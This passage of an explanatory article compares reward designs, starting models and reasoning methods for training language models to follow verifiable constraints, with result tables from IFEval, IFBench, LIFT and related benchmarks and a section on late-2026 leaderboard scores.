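**Constraints per prompt.** Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two. Longer lists also give the policy more verdicts per response, so the benefit may come from extra practice rather than from combining constraints. All these runs gave partial credit, so the benefit might not appear with a reward that requires every constraint to pass.

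One experiment trained models on all 29 IFTrain constraints plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of IFEval's. IFEval accuracy was highest with all 25, while IFBench accuracy depended less on how many were included. Training on IFEval's templates therefore mostly improves performance on those same templates.

**Ranges of values.** The policy's performance also depended on the range of numbers in its training prompts. In one run, training limits such as "at most 30 sentences" came from the range 20 to 40, while the test used 1 to 20. This run scored consistently lower on IFEval than a run whose training and test ranges matched. But an ordinary answer already meets a limit of 30 sentences, so the lower scores may only reflect a lack of practice with tight limits. A training range that included the test values and extended beyond them worked about as well as the matching range, and often better.

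Leaving all length constraints or all keyword constraints out of training reduced IFEval accuracy the most. Leaving out rules on capital letters or on format hardly mattered, and the policy still reached 89.65. However, the starting checkpoint already met 94.2% of the format constraints, compared with 68.6% of the length constraints, so it had much less to gain from practising format. The small effect of leaving out format is therefore weak evidence of transfer from the other categories.

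The starting model made a larger difference. A base model has learned only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has also learned to answer requests. Base models have no IFEval or IFBench scores before training because they lack a chat format.

| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | – | 88.2 | – | 54.1 |
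| Tülu 3 8B (built on Llama-3.1-8B) | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | – | 87.8 | – | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2, base | – | 70.4 | – | 46.6 |
| OLMo 2, instruction-tuned | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |

After training, the base models scored slightly lower than the instruction-tuned models on IFEval but two to ten points higher on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the higher IFBench scores to reasoning, because the base models used a template that told them to think before answering. Those runs also allowed responses five times as long and had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the cause is uncertain. The instruction-tuned Qwen model reached a similar IFBench score, 54.8, when its training also included conversations in which the constraint arrives in a later turn. The trained Qwen base model followed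 new constraints fairly well but solved only 15.3% of school mathematics problems, so it was not a useful assistant.

### What preference pairs leave out

Checkers can also produce preference pairs for DPO. Pyatkin and colleagues collected responses from five existing models to prompts with up to five constraints. In each pair, the chosen response met every constraint and the rejected response failed at least one. They trained with DPO and GRPO on the same 31,751 prompts, using the same checks. The runs started from two Tülu 3 checkpoints, one with only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and one with SFT followed by a round of DPO.

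| Starting checkpoint | Training method | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | DPO | 76.89 | 25.2 |
| SFT | GRPO | 85.77 | 28.6 |
| DPO | DPO | 79.67 | 29.3 |
| DPO | GRPO | 89.65 | 30.6 |

GRPO scored higher in all four comparisons, but when training started from the DPO checkpoint, its lead was ten points on IFEval, which tests familiar constraints, and only 1.3 on IFBench, which tests new ones. On 300 prompts, 1.3 points is about four prompts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of GRPO's advantage on familiar constraints therefore did not carry over to new ones.

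The pairs discard partial success in two ways. If $s_{+}$ and $s_{-}$ are the DPO scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, the loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma(s_{+} - s_{-}).$$

This formula doesn't include the number of constraints that the rejected response met, so a response that meets four of five constraints is a negative example in the same way as one that meets none. If no response meets every constraint, there is no pair, so the four composting responses would leave DPO with no pair to train on.

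This second loss mainly affects prompts with more constraints. The five models met every constraint in only 6% to 26% of cases. Of those successes, 54% were on prompts with one constraint and 2% on prompts with five. GRPO could have learned from partial successes on the discarded prompts, but it was trained on the same reduced set to keep the comparison fair. That probably helps explain why it scored only 30.6 on IFBench here, compared with 44.6 in the main experiment.

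The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of partial credit, because GRPO also trained on the policy's own responses while DPO trained on those of other models. DPO can use partial success too. The DPO-Pareto baseline in the POLPO experiments also makes pairs such as A over B.

### Scores in late 2026

When IFBench appeared in 2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. By late November 2026, Grok 4.3 led Artificial Analysis' public leaderboard, *IFBench Benchmark*, with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3, both at 82.9%. Artificial Analysis (2026) had dropped IFBench from its overall index of model ability that June because the test no longer separated the best models well enough.

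These scores don't closely follow general ability. In May, Ai2 (2026), the institute behind IFBench, reported that recent Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, although Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of the overall index. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that training on coding or tool use rarely improves instruction following. If he is right, developers have to train for it specifically.

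A high IFBench score is also weaker evidence of generalisation in 2026 than it was in 2025, because the benchmark's constraints and checkers are public and developers can train on them or on close imitations. A low score can be partly due to a model answering the request well at the expense of the constraint, since frontier models that met more IFBench constraints tended to give worse answers.

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test with both code-checked and judged constraints. It asks models to write a document on a given topic, often with separate constraints for each section. GPT-5.5 earned 96% of the available credit when constraints applied to single sections and 71% when they applied to the whole text. Kimi K3 earned 95% and 84%. These scores include partial credit, so they aren't comparable with IFBench's.

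The whole-text figures are hard to interpret. GPT-5 nano, a much weaker model, also scored 71%. The program that builds the prompts doesn't check all their constraints for conflicts, so some prompts may be impossible to satisfy. The judge is also lenient, accepting 45 of the 78 responses that human annotators had marked as violations.

### Judged constraints and requests written by people

Goldstein and colleagues also tested whether training on code-checked constraints helps with judged ones, and vice versa. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on two datasets, IFTrain and LIFT-Train. The IFTrain reward was 1 for meeting every constraint and 1/256 otherwise, which is almost the all-pass reward. The LIFT-Train reward was a weighted average of the verdicts, with most of the weight on constraints within the sections, including what each section must cover. The table shows scores in percent after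 180 training steps.

| Test | Before training | IFTrain | LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Each dataset brought a large gain on the test that resembled it and very little elsewhere. Goldstein and colleagues emphasise that LIFT-Train improved AdvancedIF and ComplexBench while IFTrain made both worse. But all four changes are below two points, and with one training run per dataset, they could be due to chance. The failure to transfer is much clearer, since a gain of 40 points on LIFT-Bench came with a gain of less than one point on IFBench. The runs differ in both data and reward, so they don't show whether partial credit transfers better than an all-pass reward.

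The five pass-rate runs by Yoon and colleagues trained on code-checked constraints. On ComplexBench, a benchmark of human-written requests and constraints, scores on format constraints rose in four of the five runs, but scores on wording, meaning and usefulness fell in all five. The policies had apparently become better at layout in general, but no better at handling the substance of a request.

Training on requests written by people has had somewhat better results. He et al. trained Llama 4 Maverick on such requests, with a fine-tuned judge and the all-pass reward. The share of AdvancedIF prompts on which the model met every requirement rose from 51.4% to 58.1%, but only to 53.6% with the pass-rate reward. The same contractor wrote the training and test requests, so AdvancedIF doesn't test distant transfer here. On MultiChallenge, a separate test of long conversations, the score rose from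 37.4% to 40.3%, a difference of only about eight prompts. The IFEval score barely changed, from 89.9% to 90.0%, perhaps because the model was already close to the maximum.

### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning could help with unfamiliar constraints because it lets the model plan. For constraint (d), the model could list a different opening word for each sentence before writing any of them. But telling a model to think step by step isn't enough. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that this instruction lowered the average score across seven benchmarks from 72.6 to 68.3 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 67.0 to 54.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. The models mostly paraphrased the prompt and overlooked constraints while doing so.

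Qin and colleagues therefore trained models to reason, in a method with three parts.

1. GRPO trains the policy on mathematics problems and prompts with several constraints. A response earns 2 for meeting every constraint, the fraction met if it meets only some, and −2 if it meets none. A separate reward of 1 or −1 depends on whether it marks off its reasoning correctly.
2. The policy also answers each prompt without reasoning. If all the reasoned answers score worse, training skips the prompt for the time being.
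3. The policy imitates answers from an expert model, which keeps its language natural and shows it what useful reasoning looks like.

The constraint reward combines partial credit with a bonus for full success. With four constraints, meeting a third adds 0.25 to the reward, and meeting the last adds 1.25.

The results depended heavily on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B's average rose from 50.6 to 62.4, but supervised fine-tuning alone had raised it to 59.7. Qwen2.5-7B gained 0.9 points over answering directly, and Ministral-8B gained 0.1. Llama-3.1-8B got stuck in endless reasoning, and its average ended at 4.1.

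The mathematics problems contributed more to the improvement than the constraint prompts did. When Qwen2.5-7B reasoned before answering, its average was 68.3 before training, 72.1 after training on mathematics alone and 73.4 after training on both. Training on the constraint prompts alone reduced it to 64.8. At least in this one set of runs, the model got better at following constraints by learning to reason about mathematics.

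Examples of good reasoning also seem to help transfer. Yang and colleagues tested this with ImpRIF, whose constraints contain hidden reasoning steps. Reinforcement learning alone raised their 8-billion-parameter model's full compliance on their own test from 19.9% to 32.0%, but its MultiChallenge score fell from 37.0% to 36.5%. Fine-tuning the model on worked examples of reasoning before reinforcement learning raised its MultiChallenge score to 48.2%. The 4- and 32-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern on MultiChallenge, and fine-tuning alone accounted for more than half of the gain at every size.

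Yoon and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with the pass-rate reward, both with and without thinking, and tested them on AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench. The reward improved 9 of the models' 18 scores with thinking and 3 of 18 without it. With thinking, the 4-billion-parameter model met every requirement on 44.6% of AdvancedIF prompts, up from 41.1% before training. Without thinking, its share fell from 30.9% to 29.0%.
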